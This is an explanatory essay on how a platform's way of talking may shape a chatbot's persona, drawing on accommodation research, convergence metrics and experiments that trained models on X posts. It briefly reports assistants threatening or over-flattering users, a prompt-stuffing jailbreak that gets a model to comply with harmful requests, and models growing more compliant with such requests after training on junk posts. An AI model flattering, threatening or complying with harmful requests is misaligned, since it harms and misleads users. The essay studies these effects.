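# How a Platform's Discourse Culture Shapes the Persona of a Model Trained and Deployed There

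## How a platform's way of talking could reach a chatbot

Some companies run both a social platform and a chatbot that answers people on it. On X, formerly Twitter, that chatbot is Grok, which the company xAI develops. X tells users in its help pages that it may give xAI their public posts, the engagement on those posts, and their exchanges with Grok as training material. People on X also call Grok into their arguments, and it answers in the thread. Grok may therefore be trained on the words of the same people it talks with. The questions are whether it comes to sound and act like them and, if so, at what point in its development or use it picks up their habits.

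### Discourse culture

A platform's *discourse culture* consists of the habits of tone, wording, argument and conduct that are common and rewarded there. A few are written down as rules. For example, *New Hacker News Guideline* (Altman, 2015) announced that the forum Hacker News was adding "Avoid gratuitous negativity" to its guidelines. Most are unwritten, and members learn them from what others post and what earns votes.

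Such habits can differ even between forums on nearly the same subject. On Reddit, r/askscience takes questions about science and bans jokes, while r/shittyaskscience is a parody of it where most comments are sarcastic. In *ValueScope*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model on each community's votes to predict how its members would receive a comment. They then had a language model make real comments more or less supportive or humorous without changing the content, and compared the predicted votes. r/askscience favored serious comments, and it favored supportive ones more strongly than the parody did.

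Whole platforms also differ, though more loosely. In *P1SCO* (2026), annotators labeled the social meaning of comments from three sites. Knowledge and conflict were more prominent on Reddit and YouTube, while support and similarity dominated on Instagram. But a platform can hold many cultures at once. In *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities*, Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026) treated each Reddit user's comments as a mixture of the community's own vocabulary and the vocabularies of communities where that user had posted the month before. The community's own vocabulary supplied about 85% of the mixture in three communities where they expected strong conformity, including r/AskHistorians, whose rules require direct, well-sourced answers. In three looser communities, including r/AskReddit and r/pics, the share was 40%. Some of that gap reflects topic, since a history forum needs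 history words. Still, a chatbot that learned from Reddit as a whole would have no single Reddit manner to converge on.

The posts that earn the most reward on a platform can also differ from its typical posts. *The Politics Attention Makes* (2026) compares the reward posts earn, in likes and other engagement, with their toxicity, which an automatic classifier scores from 0 to 1. On X, the predicted reward rises with toxicity up to a score of about 0.14 and then falls, while on Bluesky it peaks near 0.31. Yet the best-rewarded 1% of posts on X had a median toxicity of 0.039, compared with 0.065 for all the posts scored. A chatbot that imitated the most successful posts would therefore learn something different from one that imitated the average post.

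### Persona

*Persona* is harder to define. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the term has no precise definition yet for language models. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable one, defining persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. By this definition, someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because their way of responding to each situation stays the same. A chatbot's persona is therefore the voice, attitudes and way of treating people that stay stable across its conversations.

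A platform's way of talking could affect a chatbot's surface style, expressed opinions or conduct, and it could affect one without the others. Surface style includes word choice, slang and sentence length. Expressed opinions are the positions the chatbot takes on contested questions. Conduct is how it treats the user, for instance whether it corrects, flatters, insults or refuses them. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik et al., 2026), a collection of 1,098,394 posts from threads involving Grok, includes an exchange in which a user asks why a dead animal's feet move in boiling water and then swears at Grok. Grok swears too, and explains that heat acts on the proteins in the muscle. Its style moved toward the user's while the answer stayed factual. A chatbot could also do the reverse and defend a platform's favorite opinions in encyclopedic prose.

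That exchange is also a case of *accommodation*, which means adjusting one's language to the person or group being addressed. Accommodation theory is the study of how people do this. We can infer little about Grok's persona from the exchange alone, because a chatbot that curses only when someone curses at it may have the same character it always had. A more lasting change has occurred if it starts cursing at polite strangers.

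### Where the culture can get in

In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through a very large collection of text, and training adjusts it to give a higher probability to whatever piece of text came next. The result is a *base model*, which continues text and has no settled role as an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) notes that to predict the next comment in a web forum discussion well, a model has to simulate the participants, including their goals, writing styles and dispositions. If one platform's posts fill much of the collection, that platform's regulars will be among the characters the model can simulate best. A developer can also give an existing model more next-word training on new posts, which is called *continued pretraining*.

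Fine-tuning is shorter and more selective. The developer chooses examples, typically requests paired with good answers, and trains the model to respond in the same way. The result is an *instruction-tuned model*, which follows requests and answers as an assistant. A developer who takes the examples from a platform trains the model directly on that platform's habits. The model may even pick up habits from text in which no assistant appears. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters and found that some of the characters' traits appeared in the assistant, including quirks such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger.

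Next, developers train the model on human preferences. People rate or compare its answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The result depends on whose preferences are used. Raters who follow a developer's style guide teach the model the style that developer prefers. If the developer uses likes from the platform instead, the model learns what the platform rewards, which the toxicity figures suggest may differ from what its users usually write.

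An operator can change how a chatbot talks without any training by editing its *system prompt*, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. Adding a one-line instruction to be blunter can change the chatbot's voice the same day. The platform's users don't write the system prompt, but an operator who wants the chatbot to fit in can use it to describe how they talk.

During a conversation, the model computes its reply from all the text it is given: the system prompt, the user's message, the earlier thread and any posts the system has fetched. X says Grok can search the platform's public posts before it answers. A platform's language can therefore influence a model that wasn't trained on it, but only while that text remains in the model's context.

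Finally, the developer can train the model again on its conversations and people's reactions to them. X says it may use thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to train Grok. If users approve of a habit in one version, the next version may show more of it. Something similar happens to people. *Online outrage's feedback loop*, a 2021 Axios report, describes research in which social media users who received likes and retweets for expressing outrage became more likely to express it later.

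### Three rival expectations

Suppose a chatbot does turn out to resemble its platform. One explanation is that **the data set the persona**. The boldest statement of this view comes from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who studied saved snapshots of an open model, OLMo-3, from different points in its pretraining. For a trait such as rudeness, they took the model's average internal activity while it wrote as a rude character and subtracted the average while it wrote as a polite one. Adding the resulting direction back into the model makes its output ruder. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early snapshots still worked on the finished assistant. "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume," they conclude. (*Post-training* is everything after pretraining.)

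That goes further than the experiment does. The experiment established that a model's capacity for rudeness forms early and persists, but not how rude the finished assistant is when nobody prompts it to be. If post-training reduces that rudeness almost to nothing, anyone who talks to the chatbot will find it polite.

Minder and colleagues tested the influence of data more directly. They pretrained several models on the same documents, but for some models they inserted short first-person moral reflections into about 10% of the documents. They then gave all the models identical post-training. Models trained on the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others favored learning and creativity. So a difference in pretraining data can survive identical post-training. The finding has limited bearing on platform posts, however, because the benefits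 shrank when post-training did not match the persona in the reflections, and because each reflection followed a special marker that the later assistant also used, a link that ordinary posts lack.

On the second view, **the developer sets the persona** by choosing particular traits and instilling them through later training and instructions. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes how leading labs use character training, a form of post-training, to make their assistants more engaging and give them traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Even the OLMo-3 results partly support this view, since pushing the model toward rudeness had less effect after fine-tuning on polite examples. But developers' control is far from complete. *Open Character Training* also lists assistants that threatened users or flattered them excessively, which their developers probably didn't ask for.

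The remaining view is that **the audience sets the persona**, with the chatbot matching whoever is talking to it. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examined logs of ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that the models adapted to their users more than the users adapted to them. These conversations did not take place on a social platform, so a chatbot can evidently adapt to its users without being deployed on one. But the study measured word use, so it doesn't show whether chatbots also match their users' opinions or conduct.

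The formal statement of *the persona selection model* has room for all three. Pretraining gives the model a range of possible personas, some more probable than others. Post-training examples count as evidence about which of them the assistant has, and the text of the current conversation shifts the odds again. Written as a formula, treating the two kinds of evidence as independent once the persona is given:

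P(persona | examples, conversation) ∝ P(persona) × P(examples | persona) × P(conversation | persona)

The first factor on the right comes from the pretraining data and the second from the developer's training. The third comes from the system prompt, the user and any retrieved posts, so both the developer and the audience shape it. Any factor can outweigh the others if it favors one outcome strongly enough. A user who fills a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can sometimes get a model to comply with one it would normally refuse. The three expectations differ on which factor usually dominates, and the formula alone cannot show which is right.

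### Why real cases rarely separate them

A company that trains a chatbot on its own platform's data usually deploys it there too, so the training data and the users push the chatbot toward the same style. The developer may also design it to have that style. X advertises Grok as having "a rebellious streak", so a cheeky answer from Grok could come from X's posts, the company's design or the user's own cheeky tone.

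To pull the influences apart, one would train a chatbot on platform A or platform B and deploy each version on both. The developer's later training and system prompt would stay the same throughout. The expectations then predict the following:

| Trained on | Deployed on | Data set the persona | Developer sets the persona | Audience sets the persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Like A | Developer's design | Like A |
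| A | B | Like A | Same design | Like B |
| B | A | Like B | Same design | Like A |
| B | B | Like B | Same design | Like B |

Real cases mostly fill only the top and bottom rows, where the data and audience columns agree. Let s(A, B) be a score for how much more a chatbot trained on A and deployed on B resembles A's users than B's, and likewise for the other cells. Then:

s(A, A) − s(B, B) = [s(A, A) − s(B, A)] + [s(B, A) − s(B, B)]

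Only the training data changes in the first bracket, and only the audience changes in the second. If two chatbots, each trained and deployed on its own platform, differ by 40 points, the training data could account for all 40, none, or anything in between, with the audience accounting for the rest. Finding the split requires the mixed cells, where a chatbot is trained on one platform and deployed on the other.

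X allows a partial version of the comparison, because its users put questions to both Grok and a bot from another company, Perplexity. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to the two bots. If the bots behaved differently toward similar users asking similar questions on the same platform, the audience could not be the whole explanation. But the bots differ in both their developers and their data, so the comparison could not show which of these explained the difference.

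Most base models have already seen text from many platforms, so in a proper test, "trained on A" should mean continued pretraining of a base model on A's posts. A second copy of the same base model would get an equal amount of B's posts. A third copy, given the same post-training but no continued pretraining, supplies the baseline for *convergence*, which means becoming more like the other party's language than that baseline is. The questions put to each model must also match in topic. *Digital diglossia* (Al Hussen and Shormani, 2026) compared formal Standard Arabic with colloquial Arabic in 10,000 posts from X and Facebook. In posts about politics, the odds of Standard Arabic were 1.31 times as high on X as on Facebook. The paper's figures imply odds about 35 times as high for sports, and only about half as high for science. If the models were asked about different topics, a researcher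 could easily mistake a change of subject for a change of persona.

The two platforms must also differ enough in how people talk. Park and colleagues followed people who posted in more than one Reddit community. The same people wrote more formally and joked less in r/stocks than in r/wallstreetbets, a forum known for profanity and reckless trading. Their writing changed much less between r/wallstreetbets and its spinoff. If A and B were that similar, all four cells would look alike, and the persona would be attributed to the developer even though the platforms' influence hadn't been properly tested. To show that the developer is responsible, one would also have to change the later training or the system prompt and find that the persona changes too.

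The answer may also differ for style, opinion and conduct. A chatbot's slang could depend on its audience while its opinions depend on its training data, so each of the three needs its own score in every cell.

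## How people adapt to each other's language, and how it is measured

Measuring how far a chatbot's language has moved toward that of its users requires a definition of movement. Researchers who study human conversation have several, most of them rooted in accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles and colleagues began developing in the 1970s.

### What the theory predicts

*Convergence* means moving toward the other person's way of talking, as when a traveler picks up a local phrase. *Divergence* means moving away from it, as when someone thickens a regional accent in front of a stranger who has just mocked it. *Maintenance* means carrying on as before. *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais, 2011) cites a study of conversations in which Americans moved toward the Japanese rate of small listening noises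 such as "uh-huh", while the Japanese kept to their own. A speaker can also converge and diverge at once. In another study the paper cites, women talking to men matched how often the men paused but diverged from them in laughter.

People can also adapt their language to a whole social environment, such as a platform. Ruch and de Benito Moreno (2023) distinguish short-term adjustments, made within one conversation, from long-term ones.

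Much of the theory concerns motives. People converge partly to win approval, since we tend to like those who resemble us. A 1975 study found that speakers with a strong need for approval matched their partner's loudness and pauses more closely than others did. People also converge to make themselves understood. Group identity can work against these motives, because a speaker who wants to stand apart from an outside group may diverge or refuse to adjust at all. *Little chance for divergence* (Vincze, Dragojevic and Gasiorek, 2017) surveyed 124 Swedish-speaking students in Finland about when they use Swedish online with Finnish speakers, and treated identity and comprehension as separate influences on that choice.

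Listeners generally welcome convergence and dislike its absence, but their reaction also depends on why they think the speaker is converging. In an experiment that Giles helped run in Canada, French speakers heard an English speaker switch to French. They responded more warmly if they thought the speaker wanted to break down cultural barriers than if they thought the situation had forced the switch. Someone who copies a listener's accent can also seem to be making fun of it. Divergence creates distance, which speakers sometimes want. For example, a new professor barely older than the students may speak more formally than they do to establish authority.

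Speakers *over-accommodate* when they adjust further than the listener wants, often because of a stereotype. For example, they might use baby talk with an elderly person or shout at someone who is blind. Neither speaker is copying the listener, who doesn't talk that way. *Overconvergence*, a narrower term, means matching the other party more closely than people do in the same setting. Researchers can establish it by counting words, but they have to ask people whether they find the matching patronizing.

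### Scoring one writer against another

Researchers usually count *function words*, grammatical words such as articles, pronouns and negations that people use mostly without thinking. These words make up only about 0.05% of the English vocabulary but roughly 55% of the words people use. They depend less on the subject of a conversation than nouns do, so two people don't count as similar just because they both discuss football.

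The simplest score compares how often two writers use a type of function word:

style matching = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

If articles make up 6% of one person's words and 4% of the other's, the score is 1 − (6 − 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.8. A score of 1 means the rates are identical, and 0 means only one of the two used any articles.

Two people who have never communicated could easily score as high as 0.8, because all English writers need articles. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, therefore compared each model's replies with two baselines. A random line from the same collection of dialogues indicates how much matching to expect by chance, and the original reply in the dialogue indicates how much people match. If random lines averaged 0.75, a reply that scored 0.8 would be only 0.05 above chance.

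The formula gives the same score when a and b are swapped, so it can't show who adapted to whom. It is also unreliable for short messages. A five-word reply with no article scores 0 against any message that contains one, even if its writer uses many articles elsewhere.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues wanted a score with a direction, so they compared how often a feature appears in replies to messages that contain it with how often it appears in that person's replies to the same partner overall:

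turn-by-turn convergence = P(reply has feature | message has it) − P(reply has feature)

Suppose Ben replies to 100 of Ana's messages, and 30 of his replies contain a negation such as "not". Twenty of Ana's messages contained a negation, and Ben used one in 12 of his replies to those. His rate is 60% after a negation and 30% overall, and his score is the difference, 0.30. A negative score would mean divergence. Without subtracting the overall rate, anyone who uses negations constantly would appear highly accommodating.

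The score depends on Ana as well as on Ben, which is easy to miss. A little algebra turns the formula into this:

score = P(message lacks feature) × [P(reply has it | message has it) − P(reply has it | message lacks it)]

Ben used a negation in 18 of his 80 replies to messages without one, or 22.5%. So the score is 0.8 × (0.60 − 0.225) = 0.30, as before. Because of the first factor, Ben can't score above 0.8, however closely he follows Ana. If all of Ana's messages contained a negation, Ben would score 0 whatever he did, because there would be no messages without one for comparison. *A Computational Approach to Linguistic Coordination* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2012) describes this extreme case.

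Two chatbots on different platforms could respond to a linguistic feature in the same way and still get different scores because one platform's users write it more often. Reply length causes a similar problem. Nearly every long reply contains an article such as "the", so an article in the user's message can hardly make one more likely.

### Matching on Twitter, and matching people with power

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues applied the turn-by-turn score to 215,000 Twitter conversations, which they reconstructed from the tweets of 2,200 pairs of users. The typical pair had been in contact for 257 days. They calculated each pair's score separately, so that friends who already wrote alike wouldn't score well for that reason alone. They focused on 14 kinds of words, including articles, negations and tentative words such as "maybe". For 13 of them, a reply was more likely to contain a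 word of that kind if the tweet it answered did. The exception was second-person pronouns such as "you", perhaps because they refer to a different person when the other partner uses them.

The effects were modest. Two further categories, words for negative and positive emotions, scored 0.07 and 0.04. Later measurements of conversations between people are similar or lower. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* reports an average for function words of 0.036 in a collection of everyday English dialogues and about 0.02 in technical-support chats. Because people's scores vary this much, a human baseline has to come from a comparable setting.

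A shared topic could produce some of this matching. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil tested this in his thesis by comparing replies with an earlier tweet in the conversation instead of the tweet they answered. The matching was weaker, sometimes much weaker. It was also stronger in replies sent within five minutes than in those sent after three hours. A shared topic should have affected quick and slow replies about equally, so something in the latest message was probably triggering the match.

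Partners also seemed to match each other unequally. For words of certainty, such as "always", the less accommodating partner in each pair diverged on average. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers picked the lower of two imprecise scores from every pair. That can produce a negative average even if nobody diverges, just as the lower of two dice averages less than 3.5, the average for one die.

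The approval motive implies that people should converge more toward those with power over them. A rival theory predicts that high-status people should converge more, because they want to be understood. Data from Twitter did little to settle the question. Differences in followers, posting rates and similar signs of status barely predicted who influenced whom (the strongest correlation was 0.15), though follower counts are a poor measure of power.

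The thesis found clearer evidence where power was formal. In 50,389 exchanges from U.S. Supreme Court arguments, lawyers matched the justices' language more than the justices matched theirs. Lawyers also matched justices who later voted against their side more than those who voted for it, which is consistent with people converging toward those they most need to persuade. On Wikipedia, editors converged less after they became administrators. This compares the same people before and after promotion, so personality can't easily explain the change.

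### Moving toward a community

Turn-by-turn scores can miss slow change. As *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* notes, two people who keep matching at a steady rate may write more and more alike while their score stays flat. Measuring lasting change requires comparing larger bodies of text, such as a member's posts from one year and the whole community's.

One way to compare whole vocabularies is *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. Let P(w) and Q(w) be the shares of two collections that a word w makes up, and let M(w) be the average of the two shares. Then:

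JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w) / M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w) / M(w)]

The sums run over every word. The result is 0 if the two collections use all words at the same rates and 1 if they have no words in common. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words. A new member of a beer-review site writes "aroma" 80% of the time and "smell" 20%, while the site as a whole does the reverse. The divergence is 0.28. If the member shifts to using each word half the time and the site's usage doesn't change, the divergence falls to 0.07.

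Real vocabularies contain thousands of words, many of them rare, so even two random halves of one community's posts will diverge a little. This baseline divergence grows as the samples get smaller. Topic also affects this measure much more than it affects measures based on function words, so a member who switches from reviewing stouts to lagers will appear to have changed style.

The beer example has a real counterpart in *No Country for Old Members*, a 2013 study in which Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and four others followed the members of two beer-review sites. They built a statistical model of each month's reviews and measured how well it predicted each member's wording. Conventions changed over time. The label for comments on a beer's smell, for example, went from "Aroma" to "S". *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a blog post about the study, describes how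 members took up new terms for about the first third of their time on a site and then mostly kept the terms they had, whether they stayed for one year or ten.

*Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of the field, calls these periods the learning phase and the conservative phase. The community's language kept changing after a member stopped adopting new terms, so the gap between long-standing members and the norm grew even though their own language stayed the same. Measured by distance alone, their maintenance would look like divergence, so one also has to check whose language changed.

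In *You say tomato, I say the same*, Berdicevskis and Erbro (2023) tried to determine whether forum members learn from particular people or from the general tone of the forum. They studied Flashback, a forum that 24% of Swedish internet users visited in 2021. They found pairs of users who, within a year, had posted close together in the same threads at least ten times in each of two subforums. They then compared the two users' writing before and after that period, using the frequencies of the 300 most common words. To reduce the influence of topic, they always took the two users' texts from different subforums, such as home and sport.

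They ran the same comparison on pairs who had never interacted in those subforums. If everyone drifts toward the forum's norm, these pairs should grow more alike too, but interacting pairs should do so even more if people also match their partners. In the computer and culture subforums, the distance fell by 0.058 for interacting pairs and by 0.032 for the others. The researchers put the typical distance between two users at roughly 0.13. Pairs who hadn't talked to each other there therefore showed more than half the change seen in interacting pairs.

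Nine combinations of subforums had enough data. In eight, interacting pairs converged more than the others, although in three of those the difference could easily be chance. The exception was sport and culture, where interacting pairs grew slightly further apart. That combination had the most interacting pairs, 332, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the result. The evidence for a general drift is stronger than for an extra effect of contact, though even the drift might partly reflect changes in Swedish outside the forum.

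### Adaptation or selection

The members of a community can become more alike without any of them adapting, because of who joins and who stays. This is called *selection*. Suppose half of a forum's 100 members write "S" and half write "Aroma", and then 40 of the "Aroma" writers leave. The share of members who write "S" rises from 50% to 83%.

Selection is a serious possibility online because most members don't stay active for long. In data on the beer site BeerAdvocate from Stanford SNAP, a research archive, only 4,787 of 33,387 reviewers wrote more than 50 reviews. Comparing first reviews with hundredth reviews would therefore mean comparing all the reviewers with fewer than one in seven of them. *Computational Sociolinguistics*, a survey, describes a study of a breast cancer forum that has the same problem. Long-time members used more of the forum's jargon and a more informal style. They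 may have learned to write that way, or people who liked writing that way may have been more likely to stay.

Newcomers can also change the norm instead of learning it from veterans. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) examined how Instagram users misspelled hashtags about eating disorders after the platform banned the usual ones. Newcomers led the change, adopting the most extreme spellings as they entered. Those who did tended to stay active longer, and posts with more altered spellings received more likes.

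Each explanation therefore needs its own baseline. To show that Ben matches Ana in particular, researchers compare his replies with what he usually writes to her, or compare the pair with people who never talk to each other. To show that he has moved toward a community, they compare his early and late posts with the same fixed sample of its language. They should also check that he hasn't moved just as far toward a community he never joined, since some words become fashionable everywhere. To measure selection, they track who joins and leaves, and calculate how uniform the community would have become if every member had kept the wording they arrived with. Any increase in uniformity that remains came from people joining and leaving.

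A chatbot can also seem to converge with its users through selection. If people who dislike its tone stop using it, the remaining users will resemble it more, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Sending the same messages to an earlier and a later version avoids this problem.

### What applies to a model

The scores compare texts without regard to why they were written, so researchers can use them on a chatbot without deciding whether it wants anything. For the same reason, they can describe its language with terms such as convergence, divergence and maintenance. But they can't assume that it has the same motives as a person. Picking up a user's slang doesn't show that a chatbot wants approval or feels that it belongs to a group.

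Film dialogue suggests that matching can occur without the usual social reward. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil's thesis applied the turn-by-turn score to 220,579 exchanges from 617 film scripts. Characters converged on every kind of function word tested, though less than Twitter users did. Screenwriters don't receive any of the approval their characters win from each other, so the thesis takes this as evidence that matching has become part of people's idea of how conversation sounds. This evidence is weaker on motive, because screenwriters have had a lifetime of real conversations and some may imagine themselves in a character's place.

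For a language model, though, the pattern matters simply because it exists in written dialogue. A positive turn-by-turn score for negation means that a reply is more likely to contain a negation if the message it answers does. A model that learns this in pretraining will predict dialogue more accurately. It could learn the effects of power in the same way, and write more accommodating lines for a lawyer than for a judge, without being deferential itself. Blevins and colleagues suspect that very different mechanisms produce convergence in humans and models, since the two follow different patterns across features.

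Training on people's ratings could later introduce something that works like the approval motive, if the raters prefer answers that sound like them. But that preference would be the raters', and word counts can't show whether the model also develops a motive to seek approval.

The part of the theory about listeners needs the least adjustment, because the listeners are still people. A user may hear a chatbot's slang as friendly, pandering or mocking, depending on the motive they imagine behind it. The French-speaking Canadians also guessed at the speaker's motive, and their guess changed how they felt about the speaker.

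## Training on a platform's posts

Next-word training is the most direct way for a platform's habits to enter a model, because nobody has to decide which habits to teach.

### What a model learns by predicting posts

A model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Raising the probability it gives to the actual next token is the same as reducing its average *loss*:

loss = −log P(actual next token | all the text before it)

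The loss is small when the model expected what came next. Suppose that on a programming forum, 30% of replies to beginners tell them to search the archive. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the whole reply as a single choice, and let q be the probability that the model gives to this brush-off. Then:

average loss = −0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q = 0.3, so training pushes the model toward the forum's rate of brush-offs. In the same way, the model can learn the forum's slang, its usual sentence length, the opinion that tends to follow a politician's name, and whether an insult usually draws an apology or another insult.

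The training loss doesn't account for likes, so a post that nobody read counts as much as a viral post of the same length. A model trained on a random sample of posts therefore learns how people on the platform write, including those whose posts get no attention. To teach the model what does well on the platform, a developer has to select popular posts or repeat them in the training data.

The probabilities also depend on context. A model trained on many forums can use cues in a thread, such as its title or first reply, to infer which forum's habits apply. It could predict r/wallstreetbets posts accurately without sounding like them elsewhere. Next-word training therefore teaches a model how to write like a platform's users, but whether it does so by default depends on the rest of its training data and on its later training.

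Models need far more text to learn some traits than others. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced character traits through the pretraining of OLMo-3, the internal direction for an evil character reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens, but the direction for humor still barely worked at the end of pretraining. They suggest that malice is common and simple online, while humor requires more skill with language. A model trained on a platform known for cruel jokes could therefore learn to be cruel long before it learned to be funny.

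Models also learn different habits from formal and informal writing. *The Deontic Gap*, a 2026 paper on words of obligation such as "must" and "have to", expects models trained mainly on books, papers and structured web pages to learn to use these words as those sources do. *Testimole-Conversational* (2026), which presents a collection of 30 billion words from Italian discussion boards, recommends the posts for training chatbots because their style is usually direct, informal and conversational.

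### How much platform text current models contain

The makers of the leading closed models disclose little about their training data, so outsiders don't know how much Reddit or X text it includes. They can get some idea from open models, which take most of their text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of more than 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, which include a lot of social media. Developers usually filter what remains, for example by removing forums full of hate speech.

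*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the model that Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied, describes one such mixture. Of its 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens, 76.1% came from Common Crawl, 13.6% from academic PDFs and about 7% from code. Social media was not a separate category, though public posts could enter through Common Crawl.

Reddit influenced Olmo 3 in two less obvious ways. The developers trained a filter to recognize good web text, and one of their four sets of good examples was ELI5, a collection of answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. They used the filter's scores to decide which pages to drop and which to repeat, up to seven times. In a later training stage, 5.9% of the 100 billion tokens came from Reddit discussions on academic subjects, which a language model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions. The rewriting would have kept much of the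 information but little of Reddit users' style.

Older collections used Reddit more directly. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) lists one such collection, Pushshift, at 2 terabytes. The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection used to train several earlier open models, also drew on social platforms. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, calculate that social and other user-generated text made up about 17% of The Pile. They caution against applying that figure to closed models, and they don't know how much text from X is in current models' training data.

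Forum text is plentiful on the open web, but developers have a reason to limit it. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) sorted a large English web crawl by type of writing and found about 314 billion tokens from discussion forums, compared with 695 billion from wikis and other information sites. They trained a small model on each type and tested its knowledge and reasoning. The forum model scored noticeably lower than the models trained on instructions, descriptions or opinion pieces, and adding forum text to a good mixture also lowered its scores. These tests don't measure how a model treats people, but developers who choose data by such scores will tend to cut the text that shows how a platform's users treat each other.

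A company that owns a platform can get the posts without a public crawl, and it can train an existing model further on them whenever it likes.

### The "Brain Rot" experiment

Xing and colleagues ran a small version of that procedure. They gave four finished chatbots (Llama 3 8B, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Qwen3 4B) more next-word training on posts from X to test whether junk posts would damage them, much as trivial online content supposedly gives people "brain rot".

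They took a million public posts from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, junk posts were short and popular, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. For the second definition, they used GPT-4o-mini to separate junk, such as clickbait and conspiracy theories, from high-quality posts. Its labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

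Each training set contained about 1.2 million tokens, and the models trained on it three times. Next-word training on posts weakens a chatbot's ability to follow instructions, so the researchers then trained every model on 5,000 examples of requests with good answers. They also trained the original models on these examples to keep the comparison fair.

The table shows the scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for Llama 3 8B, which reacted most strongly. The first four are for personality traits, and the last two measure how readily the model complied with harmful requests in two safety tests, AdvBench and HH-RLHF.

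| Score | Before | Long, unpopular posts | Short, popular posts | High-quality posts | Junk posts by quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 25.8 | 46.1 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 | 24.2 | 20.9 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 26.1 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 70.6 | 82.0 |
| AdvBench risk | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| HH-RLHF risk | 57.2 | 63.4 | 70.8 | 61.8 | 70.2 |

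The rise in psychopathy from 2.2 to 75.7 looks like a chatbot turning into the worst of X. But the control posts came from X too, so the rise has two parts:

75.7 − 2.2 = (39.7 − 2.2) + (75.7 − 39.7) = 37.5 + 36.0

Only the second part comes from using short, popular posts instead of long, unpopular ones. The short, popular posts were on average angrier, more negative and more self-referential than the controls. This difference in tone fits the shift in traits, but Xing and colleagues do not claim that it caused the shift.

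The first part, slightly over half of the rise, appeared after training on posts that nobody had liked or shared. It could reflect something typical of X, but it could also be a side effect of training a finished chatbot any further. Such side effects are common. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, fine-tuned six chatbots on 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers that weren't meant to include anything toxic. Five of the six then gave toxic answers more often. For Google's Gemma 2B, the share of toxic answers rose from 1.1% to 8.8%.

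To separate the platform from the extra training, one would train another copy on ordinary web text. Xing and colleagues did this with C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and also trained a copy on random X posts. They measured reasoning, safety and the ability to find information in long documents:

| Llama 3 8B score | Before | C4 web text | Long, unpopular X posts | Random X posts | Short, popular X posts |
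|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77.2 | 66.6 | 72.1 | 66.8 | 57.2 |
| Long documents | 93.9 | 90.3 | 89.7 | 76.4 | 71.0 |
| AdvBench risk | 61.4 | 75.2 | 68.0 | 83.1 | 88.8 |

Training on random X posts did more harm than training on web text on two of the three measures, and about the same on reasoning. This comparison is the study's closest test of the platform itself, but much of the difference may come from length. About half of the X posts had 30 tokens or fewer, and only 1.3% had more than 100. The long posts did about as well as web text on long documents and better on safety. On these measures, the choice of X posts mattered more than whether the text came from X.

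A separate comparison suggests that length matters too. When the researchers selected posts by length alone, AdvBench risk was 28.6 points higher with short posts than with long ones. When they selected by popularity alone, the difference was only 6.4 points. Popularity had a larger effect than length on reasoning.

Neither the C4 copy nor the random-post copy took the personality test, so the effect of the platform on psychopathy remains unknown.

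The trait results have other weaknesses. If junk posts were driving the change, one would expect psychopathy scores to rise with the share of junk in the training text, but they did not rise steadily. For junk shares of 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%, the scores were 39.7, 39.3, 29.4, 74.1 and 75.7 under the popularity definition, and 25.8, 27.3, 23.5, 9.3 and 46.1 under the quality definition. Each mixture has only one score, so it's hard to tell how much of this is noise. Narcissism and agreeableness moved more steadily under the popularity definition, but under the quality definition, training only on junk left the model more agreeable than training on high-quality posts did.

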